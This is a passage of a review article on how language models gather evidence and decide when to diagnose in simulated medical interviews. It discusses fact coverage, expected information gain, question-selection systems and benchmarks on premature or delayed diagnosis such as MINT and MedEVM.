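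The model mostly asked for the wrong things. In 64.6% of cases, it used its six requests without asking for the fact that it ranked first in hindsight. To test whether that omission caused the errors, Ling took interviews that were heading for a wrong diagnosis and added either the top-ranked missing fact or a comparable fact from the same case. In a small set of 33 cases, the top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than the comparable fact. The advantage was only 10.3 points for the third-ranked fact, so most of the benefit comes from a few facts.

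The model also recovered badly from failed requests, and the best next step depended on the kind of failure. After asking for something it already had, it got a new fact 49.7% of the time if it switched to a different category of information and 17.1% if it stayed in the same one. After a request that matched nothing in the case, it got a new fact 65.4% of the time if it stayed and 27.6% if it switched. Ling observed these choices but didn't assign them, so the differences may partly reflect which cases were easier.

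No interviewer could reach the hindsight score, because it depends on seeing the whole case, including which tests came back abnormal. A doctor who orders a sensible test that turns out normal has not made a mistake. The result of adding the missing facts is more informative, because it shows that a single fact the patient or the file could have supplied was often enough for a correct diagnosis.

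### Coverage, and why it tracks accuracy only loosely

If missing facts cause errors, an obvious remedy is to score an interview by its *coverage*, the share of facts in the patient script that the interview brought out. An interview that brings out 12 of 30 facts has a coverage of 40%.

A model that uncovers more of a patient's facts does not always diagnose more accurately. In *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024), seven models interviewed a simulated patient on 150 cases from medical exams. The simulated patient classified each thing the doctor model said, for instance as a specific question or one too vague to answer, and replied accordingly. GPT-4 was best on both measures, with 33.9% coverage (the share of facts uncovered) and 53.3% accuracy. The Chinese model XingHuo had 28.1% coverage but only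 15.3% accuracy, while InternLM had 15.4% coverage and 30.0% accuracy. These models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same mismatch between coverage and accuracy.

*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) introduced a larger test, EviMed, partly to study coverage. It has 1,000 cases, 200 from each of five sources, which range from exam questions to rare diseases. A program broke each case into single facts. The simulated patient and a separate reporter of test results reveal a fact only when the doctor model makes a matching request. The doctor model has 16 turns. The table gives averages over the five sources.

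| Doctor model | Coverage (%) | Accuracy in interview (%) | Accuracy with full case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.9 | 56.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 56.1 | 46.5 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.8 | 40.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.4 | 32.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.1 | 22.3 | 36.5 |

GPT-5 found fewer facts than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but was right two and a half times as often. Across the Qwen family, larger models diagnosed more accurately but had hardly any more coverage, so greater size and knowledge don't seem to make a model a more thorough interviewer. Coverage still matters when reasoning ability is similar. GPT-5-mini was more accurate than DeepSeek-v3.2 when given the full case but less accurate in the interview, where it found far fewer facts. On the two sources with the hardest cases, interviews that ended in a correct diagnosis also had higher coverage than those that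 didn't.

The main weakness of coverage is that it counts every fact equally. A model that asks about diet, sleep, allergies and travel gets credit for each answer in the script, even if it never asks about a jaw symptom that matters more to the diagnosis. Long and colleagues add that several different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis, and that experts may disagree about which facts are necessary. Ling's ranking is a stricter measure. The model's first three requests found only 16% of the facts it would have ranked in its top three. This measure is also flawed, because the model being tested wrote the ranking.

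### Expected information gain

A better question is one whose answer is likely to change the list of possible diagnoses. Information theory gives a way to calculate this before asking. The starting point is *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss, and a certain diagnosis has an entropy of 0.

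Suppose a patient has disease A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.485 bits. The doctor model can ask about a rash or tiredness. A rash occurs in 90% of people with A and 10% of people with B or C. Tiredness occurs in 95% of people with A and 90% of people with B or C. For each possible answer, Bayes' theorem gives new probabilities, which have a new entropy.

| Situation | Chance of this answer | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
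|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.485 |
| Rash: yes | 50% | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.566 |
| Rash: no | 50% | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.343 |
| Tired: yes | 92.5% | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 1.472 |
| Tired: no | 7.5% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.566 |

The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, with each answer weighted by its probability:

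EIG = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)].

Asking about the rash leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.566 + 0.5 × 1.343 = 0.954 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Asking about tiredness leaves 0.925 × 1.472 + 0.075 × 1.566, or about 1.479 bits, so the gain is only 0.007. The rash question gives about 80 times as much information, although more patients would say yes to the tiredness question.

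A "no" to the tiredness question raises the entropy, because it makes the leading diagnosis less likely and brings the three closer together in probability. An answer can make a doctor less certain and still be useful. Averaged over all possible answers, though, the entropy after a question is never higher than before it.

The calculation also shows that the rash question is so good because its two answers are equally likely and each points to different diseases. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way provides little information on average, however much the rare answer would reveal.

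### Methods that choose the next question

Telling a model to ask questions is the simplest approach, and it can backfire. MediQ (2024) paired a simulated patient with a doctor model that could postpone its diagnosis and request missing information. According to *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026), MediQ's results showed that directly prompting models to ask questions could make them perform worse. Similarly, when Long and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B write out its reasoning before every question in EviMed, its coverage fell from 50.1% to 40.8%, while accuracy barely changed. The same instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 6 points. A weak model may have more trouble keeping track of a longer conversation.

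MedClarify, the system that Wong and colleagues built, calculates a version of information gain. At each turn it works as follows.

1. A language model lists five possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each.
2. It writes four questions, each meant to count against the leading diagnosis and in favor of one of the others, and a fifth question that looks for diseases not on the list.
3. For each question, it imagines a "yes" and then a "no", and writes out the new list of diagnoses in both cases.
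4. The system scores the five questions and asks the patient the best one.
5. It updates the confidence scores by Bayes' theorem and starts again, stopping after ten questions or once one diagnosis is far enough ahead.

Half of the score comes from information gain. Another 35% goes to questions whose yes and no answers point to different chapters of the World Health Organization's disease classification, so that a "no" can rule out a whole group of related conditions. The last 15% goes to questions that leave several diagnoses possible.

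In one published example, a 50-year-old man with acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. A version of MedClarify without the scoring asked ten questions, mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, including two about differences in pulse. It wrongly diagnosed acute coronary syndrome, a blockage of blood flow to the heart. The full system asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had vomited, drunk alcohol or had a fever, and it correctly diagnosed pancreatitis.

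The main results come from a harder version of the masking experiment, in which the model starts with only the patient's basic details and main symptom. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on each of the three sets of cases.

| Condition | NEJM Image Challenge (%) | MediQ (%) | MedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everything hidden, no questions | 8.7 | 26.0 | 15.2 |
| Up to ten ordinary questions | 28.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 |
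| Up to ten questions chosen by MedClarify | 36.1 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| Complete case, no questions | 36.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 |

Wong and colleagues emphasize an improvement of about 27 points, the average difference between the top row and MedClarify's row. About 21 of those points come from asking any questions at all. Choosing the questions by the score adds 5.7 points on average, a useful but much smaller gain. That gain was smaller for a stronger model, GPT-5.1, which went from 48.1% to 50.4% on the MediQ cases, the only set on which the paper's text compares the models.

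MedClarify came within about 2 points of its complete-case score, while every model in Hx2Dx lost at least 24.8 points. I would not conclude from this that MedClarify solves the drop in scores caused by interviewing. Its complete-case scores were low, partly because the cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge came without their images, so the scores had less room to fall. The simulated patient also had the entire case description, including test results, and gave clear answers.

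MedClarify's formula for information gain differs from the standard one by giving "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, however likely they are. This makes no difference for the rash question, since the two answers are equally likely. But the formula overrates a question about a sign that occurs in only 2% of people with disease C and never in A or B. In the example above, four patients in 1,000 would say yes, and the true gain is 0.009 bits. With equal weights it is 0.74 bits, more than for the rash, because the formula counts the rare, decisive "yes" as if it happened half the time. This assumes that the imagined lists follow Bayes' theorem, which a language model's lists may not, and the other parts of the score will sometimes outweigh the error. Replacing the halves with estimated probabilities of each answer would be easy to test.

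### Graphs, rivals and second opinions

Other methods look for questions that distinguish between likely diseases, but do not calculate entropy. *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) gave the model a knowledge graph that connects 338 diseases to symptoms, causes and risk factors, with 3,935 links in all. A small trained model picks the two most likely diseases from the conversation so far. The system then follows the links from those diseases to their symptoms, from the symptoms to other diseases that share them, and from there to the features that distinguish those diseases. A second model reads this part of the graph and either asks a question or gives a diagnosis.

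The researchers tested the system on 275 profiles drawn from real emergency department records, with simulated patients who described their symptoms vaguely. GPT-4.1-mini ranked the true diagnosis first 14.2% of the time on its own and 24.3% with the graph and the disease picker, which also lengthened its interviews from 7.5 turns to 14.1. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on synthetic interviews did about as well, with 25.0% in 6.9 turns. All of these scores are low, partly because the excerpt of the graph contained the true disease only 55.9% of the time, and the model is unlikely to ask about a disease that the excerpt omits.

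Marozzo and Liò's "investigator" method, from June 2026, chooses questions by looking for disagreement. One part of the system interviews the user and proposes a cause. Another keeps a list of rival causes with rough weights. A third identifies an observation that would count against the leading cause and turns it into the next question. When two parts agree, the system still looks for a rival that no answer has challenged. This resembles the doctor role in Microsoft's MAI-DxO that argues against the group.

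Marozzo and Liò tested the method on 100 technical faults from online forums, such as a water pump that sometimes wouldn't start, so the results are only indirect evidence about patients. The method averaged 79.2 on their 100-point scale for how close the diagnosis was, compared with 72.8 for a model that reasoned and asked questions without this structure, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Removing the search for contrary evidence lowered the score to 74.0. The system fairly often listed a better answer than the one it chose, so good questions alone don't ensure a correct diagnosis. Always choosing the best candidate on its list would have raised the average to 89.2.

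Long and colleagues built REFINE, a method centered on checking the finished diagnosis. One model collects facts until it rates them as sufficient, and then a model proposes a diagnosis from a summary of the facts. A verifier checks whether the facts fully support the diagnosis. If they don't, it reports what is missing to the collector, and the interview resumes.

With GPT-5-mini in every role, REFINE raised average coverage from 39.8% to 56.4% and accuracy from 40.7% to 51.5%. Ling retested it on 200 EviMed cases and found gains of 17.9 points in coverage and 14.5 in accuracy over the ordinary interview. But Long and colleagues also tried a much simpler arrangement with no verifier, in which GPT-5-mini conducted the interview, summarized it, and diagnosed from the summary. This reached 51.0% accuracy, so for this model the verifier found more facts but added almost nothing to accuracy.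 For Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier added a little more, raising accuracy from 37.6% to 39.4%.

The best result came from splitting the work between two models. Qwen2.5-7B, which had high coverage and poor accuracy, asked the questions, and GPT-5-mini organized the facts, diagnosed and verified. Together they reached 63.9% coverage and 58.2% accuracy, more than GPT-5-mini reached when it filled every role and slightly more than the much stronger GPT-5 had scored in an ordinary interview. With the roles reversed, accuracy was 27.1%. The transcript swap in Hx2Dx also suggests that the model that diagnoses best need not be the one that talks to the patient.

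### What the calculation leaves out

Expected information gain is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it, and all of these systems get those probabilities from a language model. MedClarify's scores aren't really probabilities. Its prompt sets a range of 0.9 to 1.0 for the expected diagnosis and 0.6 to 0.9 for a possible one, with a minimum of 0.1. Wong and colleagues argue that a sensible ranking is enough, and their updating did reduce the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.16, which is still large.

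A question's expected information gain can't exceed the entropy of the model's current diagnosis probabilities, so an overconfident model can undervalue useful questions. If it gives tension-type headache 98% and migraine 2%, the entropy is 0.14 bits, and every possible question looks nearly worthless, including the one about the jaw. If giant cell arteritis isn't on the list, the calculation assigns no value to finding it. MedClarify's exploratory question is meant to help with this, but the model asks it only if it scores highest. The knowledge graph imposes a stricter limit, because the original system could never diagnose a disease missing from the graph. About a quarter of the emergency patients with a definite disease had one that was missing. Won and colleagues partly fixed this by adding an "Other" category, which indicates that a disease is missing from the graph but doesn't identify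 it.

Falling entropy doesn't show that the model is getting closer to the correct diagnosis, either. Ling asked the model for its probabilities as the interview went on. Over the first three requests, the model's own questions shifted the probabilities nearly as much as facts chosen in hindsight did, but the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by only 0.08, compared with 0.30 for the facts chosen in hindsight. A method that rewards large shifts would reward the model's questions despite this small gain.

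Entropy counts all mistakes as equally bad, even when the probabilities are perfect. Suppose a patient with a headache has tension-type headache with probability 0.60, migraine with 0.39 and giant cell arteritis with 0.01. The model can ask whether the pain throbs on one side or whether the jaw hurts on chewing. For throbbing, 10% of people with tension-type headache, 90% of those with migraine and 50% of those with arteritis would say yes. For jaw pain, 2% of people with either of the two common headaches and 50% of those with arteritis would say yes. I made up these figures for illustration. The question about throbbing gains 0.51 bits and the question about the jaw 0.018, so a system that maximizes information gain would ask about throbbing.

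Of 1,000 such patients, 10 have arteritis and could go blind. Five of those 10 and about 20 of the others would answer "yes" to the jaw question, so a "yes" raises the probability of arteritis from 1% to 20%, enough to justify an urgent blood test. The answer to the throbbing question mostly affects which painkiller to recommend. Doctors therefore ask about *red flags*, the symptoms of rare but dangerous diseases, even when those diseases are unlikely. Four physicians who played patients for the system built by Won and colleagues noticed that it sometimes neglected these questions.

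A system could instead choose the question expected to prevent the most harm, counting a missed arteritis as far worse than a migraine mistaken for a tension-type headache. Someone would have to quantify how much worse, and developers have little reason to try when a benchmark scores only the share of correct diagnoses, because in this example a model that never considers arteritis loses at most one percentage point of accuracy.

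## Diagnosing too early or too late

After every answer, a doctor model also has to decide whether to ask another question. It can diagnose on too little evidence or keep asking after it has enough. In the failed headache interview, one more question, about the jaw, could still have changed the diagnosis.

### When another question is worth its cost

Stopping early risks missing a disease, while stopping late costs time and money and may put the patient through an unnecessary procedure. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, give a rule for this trade-off: order another test only if it is expected to prevent more harm than it costs. If V(t) is the lowest expected total harm from stage t onward, then

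V(t) = min { harm of acting now, cost of the next test + expected V(t+1) }.

The doctor should stop as soon as the first term is no larger than the second. Acting means treating or not treating, whichever does less expected harm. If a missed disease does harm c_FN and needless treatment does harm c_FP, treatment is better once the probability of disease exceeds c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose that missing giant cell arteritis causes 100 units of harm and treating someone who doesn't have it causes 5. Treatment then makes sense when the probability of arteritis is above 5/105, or 4.8%. The headache patient's probability is 1%, so the doctor would not treat, and the expected harm is 1 unit. If the doctor first asks the jaw question, then on the earlier figures about 2.5% of patients say yes, and they have a 20% probability of arteritis. The doctor treats them, at an expected harm of 4 units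 each. The rest say no and go untreated, at an expected harm of about 0.5 units each. The average is now 0.6 units, so the question reduces expected harm by 0.4 units and is worth asking if asking it does less harm than that.

Suppose also that a biopsy is always right and does 2 units of harm. Before the jaw question, it could prevent at most 1 unit of expected harm, so the doctor should not order it. After a "yes", it would prevent 4 units, so it is worth ordering. The decision to stop should therefore depend on the evidence so far rather than on a fixed number of questions. Foo and Chang found that the best stage at which to act varied across four sets of patient records, and that waiting for fuller information was worthwhile in only some of them.

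This rule requires reliable probabilities, which language models often lack. *MoBayes* (2026) uses a separate program to determine when to stop the interview. After a minimum number of turns, the program gives a diagnosis once the most likely disease passes a probability threshold. If no disease has passed it by the turn limit, the program gives no diagnosis. The language model phrases the questions and classifies the replies, but has no access to the probabilities. Most interview benchmarks instead let the doctor model determine when to stop.

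### The same evidence, with the question first or last

MINT, the test introduced in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* in April 2026, measures the timing of diagnosis without requiring the model to ask questions. It splits 1,035 written cases from five sets of medical questions into pieces, each with one kind of finding, such as the patient's age or the laboratory results, and gives the model one piece per turn. The average case has about nine pieces. When the 11 models received all the pieces in one prompt, they scored on average only 0.76 points lower than on the original text, so splitting the cases barely affected their scores.

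Each model saw the cases in two conditions. In the question-first condition, it saw the diagnostic question and answer options before any findings and was told to wait until it had enough information. On each turn it could wait, answer, or change an earlier answer. In the question-last condition, it saw the same findings in the same order, followed by the question and options. Because the model received all the evidence in both conditions, a difference in accuracy comes from when it commits to an answer.

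The table shows five of the models on the largest set, 600 cases from MedQA, a collection of licensing exam questions.

| Model | All pieces in one prompt (%) | Question first: first answer (%) | Question first: final answer (%) | Question last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.0 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.8 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 |
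| Med42-v2-70B | 85.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 |

When the question came first, models gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. (The paper's summary gives this figure for the models in general, but its detailed results give it beside a chart for GPT-5-mini alone.) Asking the question last raised accuracy by an average of 20.1 points over the first answers, to within about 4 points of the score on the complete case. The largest gain was 62.6 points, by the medical model Med42-v2-70B on a set of skin cases. That model had answered from the question and options alone, before seeing any findings, 99.9% of the time. GPT-5-mini did this 5.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it 3.7% of the time.

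Final answers were often much more accurate than first answers because the models could revise them. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini went from wrong to right in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%, which accounts for its whole rise in accuracy from 76.5% to 94.8%. It corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers and changed about 2% of its right ones to wrong ones. The paper reports up to 10.6 wrong-to-right changes for every right-to-wrong change among commercial models. Weak models did not always benefit. Qwen2.5-3B became less accurate, going from wrong to right in 9.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 16.0%, and it made more right-to-wrong than wrong-to-right changes on all five sets of cases.

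Self-correction also depends on what prompts the change. In MINT, models changed their answers in response to true findings, but a patient can also talk a model out of a correct answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that the model held less firmly to its initial view when a user kept raising alternative concerns.

For GPT-5-mini, then, an early answer did almost no harm as long as the conversation continued. It does harm when the first diagnosis ends the encounter, as in Hx2Dx, or when a reassured patient closes the chat. MINT may overstate how often this would happen, because its models could change their answers, and some first answers may have been provisional guesses that a model would not have submitted as final.

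MINT also shows the opposite error. With the question first, Claude Sonnet 4.6's main problem on MedQA was waiting too long. It never answered 21.7% of the cases, and MedGemma-27B never answered 50.3%. The accuracy figures must leave these cases out, since Claude's 93.2% accuracy and 21.7% unanswered add up to more than 100%. If the unanswered cases count as failures, Claude's final accuracy drops to about 73%, well below its accuracy with the question last.

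Putting the question last is useful for measurement, and the researchers call it an analytic control. It isn't a remedy, because in a clinic everyone knows from the start that the question is what is wrong with the patient.

### Marking the turn at which the evidence is enough

MedEVM, the September 2026 test by Feng and colleagues, identifies the turn at which a model should have answered in each of its 1,050 cases, which MINT doesn't do. The cases come from published reports and average 25.6 findings each. The model chooses among ten candidate diagnoses, and its first choice is final.

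In one case, a 56-year-old man has been losing hearing in his right ear for a year, 21 years after surgery on that ear. His eardrum is dull and thick. Surgeons open the middle ear and find muddy, clay-like material and thick brown fluid. The ninth finding is a tangle of branching fungal threads seen under the microscope. This is the first point at which the evidence rules out every candidate except a ball of fungus in the middle ear, so the sufficiency point t* is turn 9.

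Let s(t) be 1 if the evidence is sufficient at turn t and 0 if it isn't, and let c(t) be 1 if the model answers at that turn and 0 if it waits. The two timing errors are

premature(t) = c(t) × (1 − s(t)),

delayed(t) = (1 − c(t)) × s(t).

In a case where the model should diagnose "fungus ball" on turn 9, giving that answer on turn 7 is premature, even though it is right. If the model gives no diagnosis on turn 9, it makes a delay error. If it names the wrong disease on turn 9, its timing is right but its diagnosis is wrong.

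To find each sufficiency point, Feng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6-sol separately for the earliest sufficient turn, and kept a case only if all three named the same turn. A fourth model then had to confirm it in three separate judgments. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 of the items and, by majority vote, rated 94.0% as accurately annotated.

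The table shows when nine models answered. An extra column covers the seven that Feng and colleagues also ran in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before each response.

| Model | Premature (%) | At t* (%) | After t* (%) | Never answered (%) | Premature with reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 99.7 |
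| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 | 38.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0 | 42.7 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 | 45.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 37.0 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 37.4 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 30.9 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | 43.7 | 6.8 | 33.7 | – |

Every model answered at the right turn in fewer than half of the cases. The smallest model almost always answered too soon. The three models with the fewest premature answers reached the end of about a third of the cases without answering.

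Reasoning mode made nearly every answer premature. DeepSeek V4 Flash's share of premature answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Without reasoning, the model had left more than a third of the cases unanswered, so the fall is smaller if unanswered cases count as failures, from about 44% to about 28%. Feng and colleagues did not establish why this happens. One clue is that with reasoning on, the Qwen models put almost all their probability on one candidate at each turn, usually the wrong one. Writing out an argument for a diagnosis may make a model more confident in it without adding any evidence.

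Lack of medical knowledge explains only part of these errors. Feng and colleagues took the cases that each model had answered early and wrongly, and gave it the findings up to the sufficiency point in a fresh conversation. The models then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of their cases. The amount of evidence didn't fully determine when models answered either, since reordering the findings that came before the sufficiency point often changed the final outcome.

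### Forcing a model to wait

Blocking early answers is the most direct test of whether they cause errors. Feng and colleagues reran every case that a model had answered prematurely. Whenever the model tried to answer before the sufficiency point, the program removed the answer from the conversation and delivered the next finding. From the sufficiency point on, the model could answer or wait as before.

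Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points across the nine models. Between 32.9% and 50.5% of the cases changed from wrong to right, while only 1.9% to 6.2% changed from right to wrong. The effect on the whole benchmark depends on how often a model answered too early. Qwen3-8B did so in 1,041 of the 1,050 cases, and its overall accuracy rose by 44.9 points, while Kimi K2.5 did so in only 166 and its overall accuracy rose by 5.3 points.

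This can't fix the problem, because the program has to detect at which turn the evidence becomes sufficient. People can identify that turn only in a finished case, when they know the correct diagnosis and which findings came later. With a new patient, the doctor model can't determine whether the next question will reveal a decisive finding or whether no such finding exists.

### Checking the evidence before answering

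Feng and colleagues also built a procedure that doesn't use the sufficiency point. They compiled a reference collection from other published case reports, organized around the findings that distinguish easily confused diseases. At each turn, the system retrieves relevant pages, and the model either proposes a diagnosis or waits. A separate call to the same model reviews any proposal and must explain which findings favor the diagnosis over the alternatives, identify any missing information that could change the choice, and quote the patient's record in support. A program then checks that each quotation appears word for word in the record. The system submits the diagnosis only if it passes these checks, and otherwise waits for the next finding.

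| Model | Accuracy, alone → with checks (%) | Premature (%) | Never answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 |

The gains range from 12.0 to 51.1 points, but the largest, for Claude Opus 4.8, has little to do with checking evidence. On its own, the model rarely diagnosed too early but left 59.8% of the cases unanswered. In a separate experiment on 200 cases, Feng and colleagues showed it only its two most recent actions instead of its full history of waiting, and switched to the procedure's response format. They gave it no reference pages and no reviewer. These changes alone raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 75.0%,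 and the complete procedure reached 86.5%. A model shown a long run of its own "wait" responses may continue the pattern.

For the other four models, the same two changes lowered accuracy slightly, so their gains came from the reference pages and, to a lesser extent, the reviewer. Removing the pages lowered their accuracy by 12.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the reviewer lowered it by 3.5 to 4.5. Without the pages, the reviewer also approved many more premature diagnoses, probably because it was the same model as the one diagnosing and made the same mistakes.

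Some of the starting figures in this experiment differ from the earlier timing results. Kimi K2.6 on its own answered prematurely in 17.0% of cases in one and 49.6% in the other, and Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference. The before-and-after comparisons are still informative, but the absolute rates may depend heavily on the details of the setup.

### Instructions, and a rule with a way out

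Telling a model to be careful is easier, but it tends to replace premature diagnoses with missed ones. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, divided into up to five sections. At each section, a model could diagnose, ask for more information or decline to diagnose. Even when told to diagnose only on sufficient evidence, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that psychiatrists had judged to contain too little information. Cautious instructions reduced premature diagnoses in the step-by-step version, but the models then missed more diagnoses that the notes supported.

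Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, found that models also often choose an answer when none is correct. They removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions, and five leading models still picked one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. Safety instructions lowered these rates but did not eliminate the problem.

Instead of diagnosing or waiting, a system can hand the patient over to a doctor. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, included this option in a rule for 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. At each stage, a 7-billion-parameter language model proposed a diagnosis and the next test, and a separate program decided whether to accept the diagnosis, run the test or hand the patient over. The program estimated the risk that the current diagnosis was wrong, mainly from the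 probabilities the model gave to the nine diagnoses.

These estimates were much better than the language model's own stopping score at telling wrong diagnoses from right ones, scoring 0.853 against 0.552 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the program, the system diagnosed 78.8% of patients itself and handed over the rest. It got 16.9% of its diagnoses wrong and ordered 0.68 tests per patient. The model alone diagnosed everyone, with 30.8% errors and 1.53 tests per patient. Some of this improvement comes from handing over the hard cases. When the model's own rule could also hand patients over, the program's error rate was only 6.3 percentage points lower.

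Wu and Rus also describe how to test such a rule before using it. The developers fix the rule, try it on patients who played no part in its design, and calculate how likely the results would be if the true error rate were above 25% or the rule handled fewer than 70% of patients. They accept the rule only if the results would be unlikely in both cases. Wu and Rus acknowledge that their own results don't meet this standard, because they had already seen the test patients' diagnoses during development. Their rule was also unstable, meeting both targets in only 6 of 20 repeated splits of the development data.

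Waiting for more evidence doesn't always help, because the model must be able to find the useful part of it. In their study, the model's error rate when forced to continue was 28.3% from the patient's history alone, 27.5% after one test, 35.7% at the eighth stage and 34.3% after the full workup. Many of the requested results were missing from the records, and the model was small.

### What fixed evidence leaves out

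Requiring three models to choose exactly the same turn makes MedEVM's sufficiency points clearer, but it also affects which kinds of cases remain. Feng and colleagues had 7,472 usable questions before this step and 1,810 after it and the final quality checks. The remaining cases probably tend to have one decisive finding, such as the fungal threads, which usually comes late, at turn 21.3 on average. In ordinary practice, evidence often builds up gradually, and doctors could reasonably disagree about when it is enough.

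The sufficiency points in the psychiatric study probably reflect medical judgment rather than the habits of language models, because two psychiatrists set them. The psychiatrists agreed on the earliest sufficient section in 94.1% of the cases that both thought could support a diagnosis. When they disagreed, Presacan and colleagues used the earlier section, which favors models that answer early, and the models still often diagnosed too soon. Small errors in MedEVM's turn numbers don't explain its results. Allowing two turns of leeway reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash's premature rate only from 24.6% to 17.4%, and with reasoning on, every model tested still answered too early in at least 85.5% of cases.

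A more basic objection is that doctors often should act before they are certain. When they strongly suspect giant cell arteritis, they usually start steroids before the biopsy result, because the patient could go blind while waiting. MedEVM would count that diagnosis as premature, while Foo and Chang's rule would recommend treatment at a probability well below 100%. A premature answer in MedEVM is therefore a sign of weak evidence, but whether it is also a bad decision depends on how much waiting could harm the patient.

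MedEVM probably also exaggerates delay. It counts a case as a failure if the findings run out before the model answers, but its published instructions don't state how many findings to expect or that waiting too long counts as a failure. Some models may have kept waiting for a finding that never came. In the psychiatric test, the final prompt stated that no more information was available. Adding such a notice to MedEVM would show how many cases models still leave unanswered when there is nothing left to wait for.

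The biggest difference from an interview is that the models in MINT and MedEVM didn't ask for evidence. It came whether or not they would have thought to request it, so a model that waited was certain to receive the decisive finding. In an interview, a model that waits has to ask another question, which may reveal nothing useful, so forced waiting would probably recover less accuracy.

The interview results fit this explanation. In *MedRoundsQA*, models ended 45% to 100% of their interviews before the 20-turn limit, depending on the model, but the models that stopped early most often weren't the least accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended 44.9% of its interviews early and diagnosed 24.7% of cases correctly, while HuatuoGPT, a medical model, ended 96.4% early and diagnosed 35.9% correctly. Accuracy usually leveled off after 6 to 12 turns. The failed interviews in Hx2Dx weren't short, and Ravenda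 and colleagues conclude that too little investigation didn't cause the failures.

A diagnosis can be premature even after a long interview, because a model that spends 50 turns on the wrong questions may never gather enough evidence to support one. To tell whether the model stopped too soon or asked the wrong questions, a benchmark would have to record which diagnoses the evidence still allowed at each turn, and whether the patient or the tests could have supplied a finding that ruled out the incorrect ones.

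## How the order of questions and findings changes the diagnosis

A patient with giant cell arteritis might mention the headache before or after the sore jaw. The order could change the diagnosis in two ways. The doctor model might draw different conclusions from the same findings because they arrived in a different sequence. The first finding might also affect which questions the model asks, so that it ends the interview with different findings.

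An ideal diagnostician would reach the same diagnosis from the same findings in any order, because multiplying their likelihood ratios always gives the same product. Early findings can also steer which questions are asked next. This is often sensible, since a doctor ought to follow up a sore jaw, but it does harm when the opening points away from the disease, or toward only one of two diseases. Researchers can isolate the effect of order by delivering the findings themselves, so that the model's questions can't change what it learns. To study steering, they have to let the model ask the questions.

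### The same findings in a different order

Feng and colleagues tested the first effect on MedEVM, where the model receives one finding per turn and its first diagnosis is final. They shuffled only the findings that came before the sufficiency point. Even together, those findings were not enough for a diagnosis, so reordering them could not move that point. They tested up to four new orders per case.

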